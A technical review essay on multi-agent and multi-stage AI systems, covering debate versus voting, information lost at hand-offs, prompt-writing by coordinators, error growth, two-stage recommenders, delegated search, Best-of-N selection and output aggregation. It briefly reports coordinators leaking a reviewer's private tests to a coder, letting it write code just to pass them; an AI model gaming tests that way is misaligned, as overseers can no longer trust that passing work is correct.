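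Of 1,175 MuSiQue questions tested with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent alone answered 124 correctly, and the sequential system alone answered 72 correctly. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning but not in its final answer. In the other 101, it never appeared. Tran and Kiela attribute these failures mainly to workers that considered too many possibilities and drifted from the question. The workers seem to have lost track of the question's constraints more often than the system dropped an answer it had already found.

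In Tran and Kiela's comparison, the systems had equal limits on thinking tokens but didn't use equal amounts. On the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, it produced an average of 286 thinking tokens, while the sequential system produced 565. The limit also doesn't count the tokens used to read messages, which gives an advantage to designs such as debate. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) model the case where reading and reasoning share the same window of tokens. Communication then helps only if it raises the best attainable accuracy by more than the loss of reasoning tokens lowers it, and this condition becomes harder to meet as the window shrinks.

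They say several agents can help when the team uses more computation in total, or when a single agent can't make good use of its context. They tested the second condition by damaging the context given to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with masks or random words, the single agent stayed ahead, but at 70% the sequential system did better. The single agent stayed slightly ahead when they deleted 70% of the tokens or added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. They conclude that a staged design helps when a single line of reasoning has trouble telling relevant from misleading information. Random words only roughly resemble the long, messy records for which a designer would actually have to choose between one agent and several.

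### The same comparison under stricter accounting

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) likewise limits Tran and Kiela's result to cases where the budget is fixed and the single agent's reasoning does not degrade over longer contexts. *PACE* is mainly about baselines. Many studies compare a team of agents with one answer from one model, although the team has generated many answers. A fairer comparison is with a majority vote among independent answers from the same model.

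Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined 516 multi-agent configurations from nine studies. Teams of agents beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they lost their lead when compared with a vote among several answers. On average, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points below votes or budget-matched rivals. Six of the nine studies were designed to scrutinise multi-agent claims, so this average doesn't describe the field as a whole.

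The audit reports a deficit of just 0.7 points in Tran and Kiela's data. It also classifies their sequential design as one agent refining its own work. Excluding that design leaves only debate, which is 0.2 points ahead. But this lead depends on the 100-token runs. Over the five larger budgets, debate is 1.4 points behind in Tran and Kiela's own averages.

*PACE* also reports new experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In the first, five copies of the model debated 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, over three rounds. Every copy saw the same question, so the messages could not add information about it. Debate reached 56.7% accuracy with 19,571 tokens per question, and a vote among 16 independent answers reached 58.1% with 13,982. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. But all five debaters settled on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of questions,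 compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A downstream component that treats agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore do worse with the debaters' output than with independent answers.

The second experiment measures the loss at a hand-off more directly. Each of 200 problems has four options and ten criteria. All five agents see the same four criteria, which favour a decoy. The other six favour the right answer, and each agent sees only two of them, though together the agents have enough information to identify the right answer.

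| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One pass with all the evidence | 0.925 | 777 |
| Vote among five agents with split evidence | 0.077 | 3,965 |
| Debate among five agents with split evidence | 0.182 | 23,604 |
| The same debate, with messages from other problems | 0.248 | 34,819 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. Debate was more accurate than the vote, but it used thirty times as many tokens as the single pass and was only a fifth as accurate. The agents did not share most of their evidence, and all of them disclosed all their private criteria in only 6% of problems. They also conformed to the group. An agent that had chosen the decoy abandoned it 4% of the time when its four peers also named it, but 63% of the time when the messages came from other problems. The messages therefore passed on the group's mistaken opinion more reliably than its evidence.

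None of the agents had any reason to hide what it knew. But the task is artificial and the model weak, and these figures may not hold for stronger models. A further run with a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed an even larger gap, scoring 0% with split evidence and 100% with all of it, but it covered only 50 problems.

### From the coordinator to its sub-agents

Information also has to travel from the coordinating model to its sub-agents. Each sub-agent starts with whatever the coordinator puts in its prompt. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write these prompts in 110 scenarios with two to six roles, such as a coder and a reviewer. Each scenario supplies 7 to 13 fragments of information, including one distractor, typically a tip on writing prompts, which may look useful to the coordinator but is of no use to any sub-agent.

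In the assignment task, the model lists the fragments each role needs. In the writing task, it composes the prompts from the same fragments, and a program checks which fragments each prompt contains. A model passes a scenario only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else.

Across both tasks, 33 models averaged a 17.2% pass rate. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 62.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra at 42.7%. The best models from DeepSeek and Anthropic scored 32.0% and 31.4%. These low scores partly reflect the all-or-nothing rule. Claude Opus 4.8 passed only 17.7% of the assignment tests, yet it included 95.3% of the required fragments, and 94.3% of the fragments it assigned belonged where it put them. A model with a 95% chance of getting each of 20 independent assignments right has only a 36% chance of getting them all right.

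Sun and colleagues describe five kinds of failure. Models often passed the distractor on to sub-agents. They also gave one role information meant for another. For example, they showed a coder the private tests that a reviewer would later use, so the coder could write code just to pass them. In the assignment task, the average model misplaced about 2.2 fragments per scenario, and GPT-5.5 misplaced about 0.5. A third failure was confusion over which role owned which file. In one layout with separate planning and coding teams, models sent file instructions to the wrong role about a quarter of the time.

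Models also dropped background that several roles shared, and reviewers failed to receive it in 17% to 45% of cases, depending on the layout. In the fifth failure, a model put the instruction to read a file inside that file, so the sub-agent would see the instruction only after it no longer needed it. Sun and colleagues group this with prohibitions on things the sub-agent would never have attempted on its own.

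Dropping background loses information in the strict sense. A circular instruction has the same effect because the text arrives too late. The other failures supply too much information or send it to the wrong place. An ideal reader could ignore the surplus, but a limited reader may not. Private tests do harm when they reach the coder because the coder can use them.

Sun and colleagues never ran the sub-agents, so the benchmark measures only the prompts, not their effects. A misplaced prompt-writing tip may do no damage, while a single missing fragment could ruin the whole task. The five researchers also wrote the answer key themselves and didn't check whether outside annotators would agree with it.

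### Hand-offs between firms

When the components belong to different firms, a downstream firm often can't inspect the upstream models at all. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) study two consequences of this in *AI Supply Chains*.

The first concerns explanations. Suppose an employer must explain why its hiring tool rejected an applicant, and the tool uses scores that another firm's model computed from the application. The employer's complete system is

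f_v(x) = h_v(x, f_p(x)),

where x is the application, f_p is the upstream model and h_v is the employer's own model. A common type of explanation is a local linear one, which estimates how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. An employer that can't query f_p has to take the upstream firm's explanation and multiply it by its own, using the chain rule from calculus.

Errors multiply along with the explanations. If three stages each double a small change, the true overall effect is a factor of 8. If each firm overestimates its own factor by 10%, the combined estimate is 2.2³, or about 10.6, which is a third too high. Hopkins and colleagues treat random errors with a mean of zero. For a chain of depth d, where e₁ is the expected squared error at the downstream end and e_d the error at the top, they prove that

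e₁ ≤ C^(d−1) e_d + K(1 + C + … + C^(d−2)).

C and K depend on the sizes of the explanations and the variance of each firm's estimation error. The bound grows exponentially with depth if C exceeds 1 and levels off if C is below 1.

They also simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data. As the chains became longer and wider, the direction of the combined explanation differed more from that of an explanation computed with access to the whole system. Someone who followed the combined explanation to reverse a decision also had to change more about themselves than someone who followed the whole-system explanation.

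The other case study concerns choices that a base model's developer makes for everyone downstream. Hopkins and colleagues model a base model as a weighted sum of features, Σφ_i(x)w_i. A downstream firm fine-tunes it by keeping the features φ_i and learning new weights r_i. The developer has trained the base model so that its output hardly varies with a sensitive attribute such as sex, and ε_p is the largest variation that remains. The downstream firm ends up with variation ε_v in that attribute, and wants to keep the variation in some other attribute below η_v. The theorem states that

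(ε_v/ε_p) · C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v · C₆,

where ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights, and C₅ and C₆ depend on the features and the weights. The downstream firm can undo the developer's constraint, which makes ε_v large relative to ε_p, but this requires larger weights. Its own constraint requires small ones. The firm may therefore be unable to do both, even though the developer never considered the firm's use of the model.

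Hopkins and colleagues stress that this isn't an argument against fairness constraints, since any upstream design choice could have such effects. The theorem assumes that fine-tuning only reweights existing features. A firm that could retrain the features would have more freedom, but it would need access to the base model and the money to retrain it.

### How errors grow with the number of agents

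When agents work on different parts of a task, one mistake can make the whole result wrong. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that such agents provide no redundancy. Suppose an insurer uses five agents, each wrong one time in ten, independently of the others. If all five answer the same question and the majority decides, the result is wrong in 0.9% of cases. If each checks a different condition of the policy and the verdict is right only when all five are, the verdict is wrong in 41% of cases.

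*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a bound on failure for separate parts. If n workers each fail independently with probability p, the whole fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most n times the failure rate of one worker. If a central checker catches each error with probability d, the same reasoning lowers the limit to n(1 − d) times that rate. For the insurer, a checker that catches three errors in four would reduce the failure rate from 41% to 12%, provided that it actually checks the work and adds no errors of its own.

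Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured error growth in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Compared with a single agent, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. These much-cited figures refer to errors in the record of the agents' steps, not to failed tasks. Failed tasks could rise 17.2 times only if a single agent failed on fewer than 6% of them, and the agents failed far more often than that. Measured by finished tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. *Biological Motifs* also warns that the figures average over different tasks and designs and don't fit its formula, so 17.2 and 4.4 don't show that the coordinator caught three errors in four.

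The type of task mattered more. On financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms. On planning tasks, where each step constrains the next, every multi-agent design did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If that pattern holds, then as models improve, there should be fewer tasks where the benefits of a team outweigh what is lost in hand-offs.

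A central coordinator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted a contagion model to the spread of a mistake between agents. The fitted rate of spread was 0.67 when all messages passed through a hub and 0.37 when agents communicated directly. The error had reached nearly all the agents by the end in both cases, but it spread faster through the hub. These findings are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues if a hub's effect depends on whether it checks messages or only relays them.

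### Tested and untested remedies

The most direct evidence supports passing on fuller records. Sehgal and colleagues replaced the fixed-length cut with one that keeps whole rows and every field. When they replayed 864 recorded tool results through both, the original cut broke every result over the limit and the new one broke none. Their controlled experiment showed that this saves work, but has not yet shown that it improves accuracy. On the problems in *PACE*, one reader with all the evidence did five times as well as agents that each had part of it and had to tell each other about it. Full records help less when a single agent can't cope with their length or quality, as with Tran and Kiela's heavily corrupted contexts.

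The evidence for structured reports is more limited. The repaired harness automatically passes on each worker's findings, but Sehgal and colleagues don't estimate the effect of this separately. Sun and colleagues tried three ways to improve the prompts that coordinators write. Asking three small models to list what each role needed before writing the prompts did not raise the pass rate. Worked examples helped one of the three models, mainly in scenarios with few roles. More reasoning did not reliably help either. GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% of a smaller set of scenarios at medium effort and 53.3% at both low and high effort. Sun and colleagues advise engineers to inspect coordinators' prompts before using them.

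The remedy with the strongest theoretical support is letting the recipient go back to the source, but apart from Shin's debate experiment it has had little testing. Sehgal and colleagues let their agent request further pages of a long result, but every result fitted on the first page, so the agent never did. Hopkins and colleagues note that a downstream firm could query upstream models directly, but a single explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries. They recommend shorter chains, or stricter accuracy requirements for upstream firms as the chain grows, but have tested neither.

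When all the agents have the same evidence, the remedy that uses the least compute may be to drop the exchange of messages. In the MMLU-Pro experiment, a vote on the debaters' first answers would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.8 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

Sehgal and colleagues also propose that every harness report how much of the evidence survived each boundary, alongside the usual accuracy score. Nobody has shown that this figure predicts performance on harder tasks. But an engineer can check for the fault they found without running a model, by passing an oversized file through the harness and checking whether its last record comes through.

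## Choosing from and combining what upstream components supply

An upstream component may supply options instead of evidence. A retriever passes on five documents out of millions, a booking assistant proposes a flight, and a language model drafts ten answers for another program to choose from. Even a perfect chooser can't select the best option if it never receives it, just as a flawless decider can't apply an exclusion missing from the paragraph it reads. Options differ from evidence in that a downstream component can combine several of them, possibly into something no upstream component could have supplied alone.

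### Regret in two parts

Large recommender systems, such as those at YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest, choose items in two stages because an accurate model is too slow to score billions of them while a user waits. Several fast programs, called nominators, each pick a candidate from a pool of items. A slower, more accurate ranker then chooses among the candidates.

Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, measure the performance of such a system by its regret, the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made. Let r* be the value of the best item overall, r̃ the value of the best item among the candidates, and r the value of the item that the ranker shows. Subtracting r̃ and adding it back gives

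r* − r = (r* − r̃) + (r̃ − r).

The first bracket is the nominators' regret and the second is the ranker's. Neither can be negative, so a good ranker can't make up for a bad shortlist.

Suppose three options are worth 10, 6 and 5, and the nominators pass only the last two to the ranker. A perfect ranker would pick the option worth 6, a loss of 4 compared with the best option. A poor ranker that picked the option worth 5 would lose 5, so replacing it with a perfect one would recover only 1. An engineer can use the identity to decide which stage to work on, but r* is hard to measure because a running system records how users respond only to the items it shows.

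### Why many weak nominators can be enough

In Hron and colleagues' experiments, every component predicted an item's value with a linear model. The ranker could use all of an item's features, while each nominator could use only a random subset. The experiments used a synthetic dataset and one from Amazon product reviews. On the Amazon data, the system received a reward of 1 for naming a category the product belonged to and 0 otherwise. For comparison, they ran single-stage systems with the same restricted features as the nominators.

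The two-stage systems had much lower regret than these single-stage systems, because the ranker could use its extra features to correct the nominators. Regret also fell as the number of nominators grew. Most of the regret came from preselection when there were few nominators, and from the ranker when there were many.

The nominators needn't be good for this to happen. About 10% of the items in the Amazon data earned the reward. If ten nominators each pick at random from a separate pool, they all miss with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the ranker receives at least one optimal item about 65% of the time. With five random nominators, the figure is 41%, and with twenty it is 88%.

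This depends on good items being common and on the pools being separate. If only one item in 1,000 is good, and ten nominators each pick one at random from their own pool of 100, the good item reaches the ranker 1% of the time. The insurer's retriever is closer to this case, since a policy may have a single endorsement that matters. And if all ten nominators apply the same rule to the same pool, they all nominate the same candidate.

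### What separate training does to each stage

Developers often train the ranker and the nominators independently. This usually works for the ranker. Some learning algorithms guarantee limited regret even if an adversary chooses the items on offer in each round based on everything that has happened so far. Nominators can't do more harm than such an adversary, so a ranker with this guarantee keeps it in a two-stage system, with no change to its training (Hron and colleagues' Proposition 1). However, the guarantee compares the ranker's choice only with the best candidate it received. If the nominators always leave out an item worth 10 and offer items worth 5 and 6, a ranker that always picks the 6 has no regret by this measure, even though the system loses 4 every round.

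Training the nominators is harder, because a nominator gets feedback only on what the ranker shows. It can learn from every item shown ("training on all") or only from the shown items in its own pool ("training on own"). Proposition 2 shows that either method can fail permanently, and that one can fail where the other succeeds.

One of the small examples in the proof has three items, A, B and C. The first nominator always proposes A because its pool contains only A. The second nominator chooses between B and C with a linear model that uses two of the items' three features.

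| Item | True value | Visible features | Prediction, trained on all | Prediction, trained on own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | (0, −1) | −0.375 | Not in pool |
| B | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | (0, 1) | 0.375 | 1 |

The second nominator represents A as the exact opposite of C, so a linear model that predicts a positive value for one must predict a negative value for the other. Training on all three items produces a compromise that undervalues C, and the nominator proposes B. Even a perfect ranker then earns only 0.5 in every round, however much data the system collects, while choosing among the three items at random would earn 0.58 on average. If the nominator is trained without A, which it can never propose anyway, it proposes C.

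The example for the other method adds a fourth item, and the four are worth 0.75, 1, 0.17 and 0.875. The first nominator again has only the first item. The second nominator proposes the worst of its three items if it trains only on its own pool, and the best if it trains on all four.

Hron and colleagues summarise the proposition by saying that both methods can do no better than random recommendation. This is true of the three-item example, but in the four-item one, a perfect ranker would fall back on the first nominator's item and earn 0.75, slightly more than the random average of 0.70. Formally, the proposition is that regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the system never learns to recommend optimally. The examples are also worst cases, with linear models and pools chosen to make the methods fail.

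A well-trained ranker can make matters worse by depriving a nominator of feedback. *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) describes a deadlock with three items worth 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75. One nominator can propose only the item worth 0.5, and the other chooses between the remaining two. Both use LinUCB, an algorithm that adds a bonus to items whose value is uncertain so that they get tried. The ranker already estimates every value correctly, so whenever the second nominator proposes the item worth 0.25, the ranker shows the one worth 0.5 instead. The second nominator never gets feedback on the 0.25 item, so its uncertainty about that item never shrinks, and it keeps proposing it instead of the one worth 0.75.

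The proposed remedy is to share the ranker's estimates with the nominators. When a nominator's estimate for the item it has just proposed is more uncertain than the ranker's, the algorithm adjusts the nominator's estimate and uncertainty to match the ranker's. In simulations of the three-item problem, additional training for the ranker raised regret when the stages learned separately and lowered it when they shared estimates.

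### Learning which nominator should cover what

Dividing items into pools badly can ruin a nominator's performance, so a better division might restore it. Hron and colleagues (2021) propose learning the division with a "mixture of experts", in which the nominators are the experts and a gate weights each one for each item and user. Training adjusts the nominators and the gate together so that the weighted predictions fit the observed rewards. A nominator that predicts some items well gets more weight on them, and so specialises in them further.

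Experiments on 100 categories from the Amazon data, with ten or twenty nominators, compared this method with the same model using random, fixed pools. The learned division improved precision and recall among the top five recommendations in most configurations. It did worse mainly with the smallest training set, of 100 examples per item, and with the most detailed item representations, which suggests overfitting. An engineer can also use the gate only during development, derive fixed pools from its weights, and deploy the two stages on existing infrastructure.

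The gate coordinates the nominators with one another, but it doesn't take the more general approach of training them jointly with the ranker. Hron and colleagues also had no access to a production system, so they tested the remedy on recorded data.

### When the proposer has its own preferences

All the nominators above have the system's success as their objective. Suppose instead that the insurer lets an airline's assistant find a replacement flight for a stranded customer. The assistant examines several flights and proposes one. The insurer can't see the others and can't pay the assistant more for a better proposal. It can only announce in advance which proposals it will accept.

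*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) analyses this problem. The agent draws n options independently from the same distribution. Option i is worth x_i to the principal and y_i to the agent, and these two values can be related in any way, including as exact opposites. The benchmark, or first-best value, is what the principal would get on average by examining n options itself and taking the best. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that there is a threshold θ such that the principal gets at least half the first-best value on average if it accepts only options worth at least θ to it (or, for some distributions, strictly more than θ).

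Their proof relies on prophet inequalities, which are results about a person who must accept or reject each offer before seeing the next. Such a person can secure half of what a prophet who foresees every offer would get. The argument carries over because it works no matter which acceptable option is taken. It can be sketched in three steps for distributions without ties.

1. Let M be the value of the best of the n options to the principal. Choose θ so that M is at least θ with probability ½. The principal then gets at least θ half of the time, which contributes θ/2.
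2. The principal may also get more than θ. For any option i, the probability that all the others fall below θ is at least ½, and it doesn't depend on x_i. If they all do and option i passes, the agent has to propose it. The average excess over θ is therefore at least half the sum of E[max(x_i − θ, 0)] over all options, which is at least ½E[max(M − θ, 0)].
3. Adding the two parts gives at least ½(θ + E[max(M − θ, 0)]). Since M is never more than θ + max(M − θ, 0), this is at least ½E[M].

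Suppose, for example, that the assistant examines three flights, and each flight's value to the insurer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The assistant's preferences are the exact opposite of the insurer's, and a rejected proposal is worth nothing.

| Arrangement | Average value to the insurer |
|---|---|
| The insurer searches for itself | 75 |
| The assistant proposes whatever it likes | 25 |
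| The insurer accepts only flights worth 79 or more | 44 |
| The insurer accepts only flights worth 50 or more | 61 |

The proof uses a threshold of 79, which secures more than half of 75, as guaranteed, but leaves the insurer with no flight half of the time. A threshold of 50 does much better, so a designer who knows the distribution should look for the best threshold and treat the guarantee as a minimum.

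The guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, if the two parties' values are independent and no single value has positive probability. It rises to about 74.5% if the values are independent and the principal can also see what the proposal is worth to the agent. The principal then sets a higher bar for proposals the agent values highly. In another version of the model, the options are public, but each may be infeasible and the agent incurs a cost to check. The principal can again secure half of the benchmark, but the acceptance rule must also account for the cost of checking each option and its chance of being feasible.

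*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of costly search problems, uses the term "delegation gap" for the principal's loss from handing over the search. It also describes later work by Bechtel and colleagues that extends the version with infeasible options to principals who may take several options, subject to constraints on which ones can be combined.

The guarantee covers both a biased vendor and a badly trained component, because a threshold is a decision rule, not a payment. It requires the agent to propose an acceptable option whenever it has found one. The principal also has to know n. If the insurer sets its threshold for twenty flights but the assistant examines only two, most proposals will fail. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the agent has searched matters more than knowing what it stands to gain. The principal must also be able to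 judge the proposals it receives. The insurer can check a flight's price and arrival time, but many systems judge proposals with another model, which makes its own mistakes.

### Picking the best of many answers

Best-of-N sampling is a common way to get better results from a language model. It generates N answers to the same prompt, scores them with a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is, and returns the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how well this method can work when the scores are imperfect.

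The answer depends on coverage, which is how readily the language model produces good answers in the first place. Let π_ref(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and let π* be a better way of answering that we would like to match. The coverage coefficient is

C = E[π*(y) / π_ref(y)],

averaged over answers y drawn from π*. If π* always gives one particular answer, and the model gives that answer with probability p, then C = 1/p. For an answer that turns up once in 100 attempts, C is 100. A high coefficient therefore means poor coverage.

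Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the language model's own answers. Huang and colleagues prove that for any C of at least 16 (up to the largest value possible for the model), and for any method of selection, there are true rewards and scores consistent with these figures for which the expected loss relative to π* is at least

¼ √(C ε²).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, this comes to 0.125 on a scale where the best answer might be worth 1. Generating more answers can't remove this loss, because the bound holds for every N.

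A reward model's average error can be small even when its errors on rare answers are large. If the best answer has a probability of 1%, the model can misjudge it by 0.5, score every other answer exactly right, and still have an average squared error of only 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.05². The worse the coverage, the less one can infer from the average error about the scores of the answers that matter.

The same weakness explains why Best-of-N can get worse as N grows. Suppose a model answers correctly one time in ten, and one time in 1,000 it produces a wrong answer that the reward model scores above all others. With N = 10, the system returns a correct answer about 65% of the time. This rises to 95% with N = 50 but falls to 37% with N = 1,000, because that many samples usually include the flawed answer. In the two-part identity, a larger N reduces the regret of preselection but can increase the regret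 of choice. The reward model here stays the same, whereas the ranker in a recommender system can learn from the response to each item it shows.

Huang and colleagues prove that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible guarantee only if coverage is good in a stricter sense, which requires the ratio in the formula to be bounded for every answer, not just on average. They propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, that penalises departures from the language model's own probabilities, so a high score counts for less if the model would rarely give that answer. This method attains the best possible guarantee under the weaker form of coverage, and its guarantee doesn't deteriorate as N grows. In a test on school-level maths problems, the accuracy of Best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, while that of the new method levelled off. Users of the new method must set the strength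 of the penalty and have access to the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers, which not every vendor offers.

### Combining outputs that no prompt could produce

A component that chooses among options can never do better than the best one it receives, but a component that combines them may. Many systems give several copies of one model different prompts and merge the results. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) examines when this gives the designer something that one prompt to one copy could not.

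A list of non-negative numbers x = (x₁, …, x_M) represents each output, and each number measures how much of one characteristic the output has. For a list of academic references, x₁ might measure how much of it is about macroeconomics. The designer can't reward these characteristics directly, only coarser features such as "economics", each of which increases with a weighted sum of the characteristics. Weights that lump characteristics together represent the limits of prompting. The model picks the output that maximises the reward, subject to a cap on the total x₁ + … + x_M and to constraints that represent the limits of its abilities. For example, the constraint x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂ means the model can't produce the third characteristic without at least as much of the first two combined.

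An output is "elicitable" if the model would choose it under some reward and budget, where the reward must not fall when all the features rise. Combining outputs adds power if each of them is elicitable but the result is not.

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan identify three mechanisms that can cause this. They illustrate each with an example that has three characteristics and two features, x₁ + q·x₃ and x₂ + q·x₃, where q sets how much the third characteristic contributes to both features.

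| Mechanism | q | Constraint on the model | Inputs | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility expansion | 2 | x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂ | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | Minimum: (0, 0, 1) |
| Support expansion | 0.6 | None | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | Average: (½, ½, 0) |
| Binding set contraction | 0.2 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₃ | (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | Minimum: (0, 0, 1) |

**Feasibility expansion** produces an output that the model can't produce at all. For example, x₃ could represent genuine references, and x₁ and x₂ two kinds of invented ones. The model can't list genuine references without inventing some, but if two prompts lead it to invent different ones, keeping only the references that appear in both lists removes the invented ones.

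**Support expansion** produces an output with characteristics that an input lacked. In one example, the designer wants equal amounts of x₁ and x₂, which the model can supply. But (½, ½, 0) scores only 0.5 on each feature, while (0, 0, 1) uses the same budget and scores 0.6 on each, so it earns more than the equal mix under any reward the designer can write. The designer can still get the equal mix by rewarding each feature separately, which makes the model produce pure x₁ or pure x₂, and then averaging the two outputs.

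**Binding set contraction** is the least intuitive of the mechanisms. The designer wants x₃ alone, which is feasible but scores only 0.2 on each feature, while the mixture (¼, ¼, ½) scores 0.35 for the same budget. Without the constraint, a model rewarded for the first feature would produce only x₁. The constraint forces it to add an equal amount of x₃, and taking the minimum of two such outputs removes the x₁ and x₂. A constraint is "binding" when an output has reached the constraint's limit, as both inputs have here, though their combination has not, since 0 is less than 1.

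Whatever the features, a combination adds power only if it uses at least one of these mechanisms. Either the result is infeasible for a single model, or it differs from each input through support expansion or binding set contraction. The proof assumes that every input is elicitable, meaning that no feasible change to it would use less of the budget without lowering any feature. Suppose that, for some input, the combined output has no characteristic that the input lacks, and every constraint binding on the input also binds on the combined output. Any small change that is possible from the combined output is then possible from that input too. If the combined output weren't elicitable, some such change would improve on it, and the same change would improve on the input. That would contradict the assumption that the input is elicitable.

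Feasibility expansion always adds power, but the other two mechanisms may not. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan also prove an exact condition for adding power. Roughly, a single improving change must be possible from the combination but blocked for every input, and it must exceed the inputs' limits by a large enough margin.

If a model has no constraints on its abilities, keeping only what several outputs have in common never adds power, because the overlap contains nothing new and there are no constraints to escape. Merging outputs can still help, because support expansion depends only on the limits of prompting. Better models may therefore make filtering by agreement less useful while leaving a reason to divide a task among several prompts. Selecting one output unchanged can't add power either in this theoretical model, which assumes that each prompt has a fixed result. Best-of-N's gains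 come from randomness, which that assumption excludes.

### The reference-list experiment

Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tested whether language models behave at all like this by asking GPT-4o-mini for lists of papers. The permitted prompts included or excluded certain topics, and the researchers combined two lists by taking their union or their overlap. The same model judged what share of the titles belonged to each topic. They averaged each prompt's results over 30 runs and searched all the permitted prompts for the one that came closest to the combined list.

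| Mechanism | Lists combined | Combined list | Closest single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support expansion | Union of "computer science theory" and "economics" | 43% complexity theory, 47% macroeconomics | 74% complexity theory, 0% macroeconomics |
| Binding set contraction | Overlap of language processing without vision, and vision without language processing | 87% deep learning, 0% older language methods | 83% deep learning, 11% older language methods |
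| Feasibility expansion | Overlap of "blockchain or cryptography" and "blockchain or distributed systems", each excluding the other's second topic | 67% blockchain, 22% distributed systems | 67% blockchain, 39% distributed systems |

The first gap is large and the other two are modest. In the first two experiments, combining lists overcame a limit that the researchers had imposed. When they let a single prompt name complexity theory and macroeconomics directly, it produced a list with 52% of one and 51% of the other. Naming deep learning and excluding the other topics gave 96%. A designer who knows exactly which topics to ask for should ask for them directly. Combining lists is useful when the designer can't put the requirement into words, or when the model misreads it.

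The third experiment is better evidence of a limit in the model because its prompts could use the same topics as the scoring. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan report similar results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini in almost all of the variations they tried. But they built each setup to display one mechanism, so the results show that the mechanisms can occur with real models, not how often they account for the success of systems in use. They suggest looking at refusals, since models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, and feasibility expansion could remove this kind of unwanted side effect.

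### Why more copies of the same agent stop helping

Whether a system selects or combines, it benefits from upstream components that supply different things. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, try to quantify this with information theory. Let X be the question, Y the right answer and Z₁, …, Z_n the outputs of n calls to the agents. Then

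I(Z₁, …, Z_n; Y | X) ≤ H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known. However many agents there are, they can't remove more uncertainty than there is.

This ceiling follows directly from the definition of mutual information, and it is the same for identical and diverse agents. The difference between them comes from how much each new call adds. If the outputs are independent of one another given the question and the right answer, then call i adds

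I(Z_i; Y | X) − I(Z_i; Z₁, …, Z_{i−1} | X).

The first term is what the call would contribute by itself, and the second is its overlap with the earlier calls. For example, suppose the answer is yes or no with equal probability, and each agent is right 80% of the time. The first agent supplies 0.28 bits. A second agent adds 0.18 bits if its errors are independent of the first's, and nothing if it always repeats the first.

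The last case breaks the formula's assumption, since an agent that shares another's mistakes isn't independent of it given the right answer. Shared mistakes are also the most obvious reason why copies of one model would be redundant, so the formula leaves out part of what it is supposed to explain. Applying the ceiling to benchmarks raises another problem. A maths question determines its own answer, so H(Y | X) is strictly zero and the inequality has no content. The inequality becomes useful only if we read H(Y | X) as the uncertainty of somebody who can't work out the answer, which standard information theory doesn't account for.

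Yang and colleagues define K, the number of "effective channels", as the number of agents' contributions that don't duplicate one another. If each channel independently reveals any given piece of the missing evidence with probability α, on average at most (1 − α)^K of the uncertainty remains after K channels. With α = 0.3, two channels leave at most 49% and four leave at most 24%. This fits the familiar pattern of quick gains that then shrink, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are idealised.

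The experiments are more informative than the bounds. They used three small open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) on seven benchmarks. Sixteen identical agents voting on the answer averaged 65.3% accuracy. Two agents with different models and personas (instructions such as "you are a careful logician") reached 67.7%, and the best diverse group reached 76.9%. Debate gave nearly the same results as voting. Groups of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, and diverse groups at about eight.

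The figure for identical agents is an average over the three models, each run separately. A designer could have used the best of the three, so part of the advantage may come from including a stronger model rather than from diversity. Results from closed models are mixed. On a test of formal logic, personas raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 0–6% to 35–55%. The initial scores were below chance, which suggests that something had gone wrong with the default prompt and the personas happened to fix it. With GPT-4.1-mini, going from two diverse debaters to sixteen lowered accuracy from 51% to 43%.

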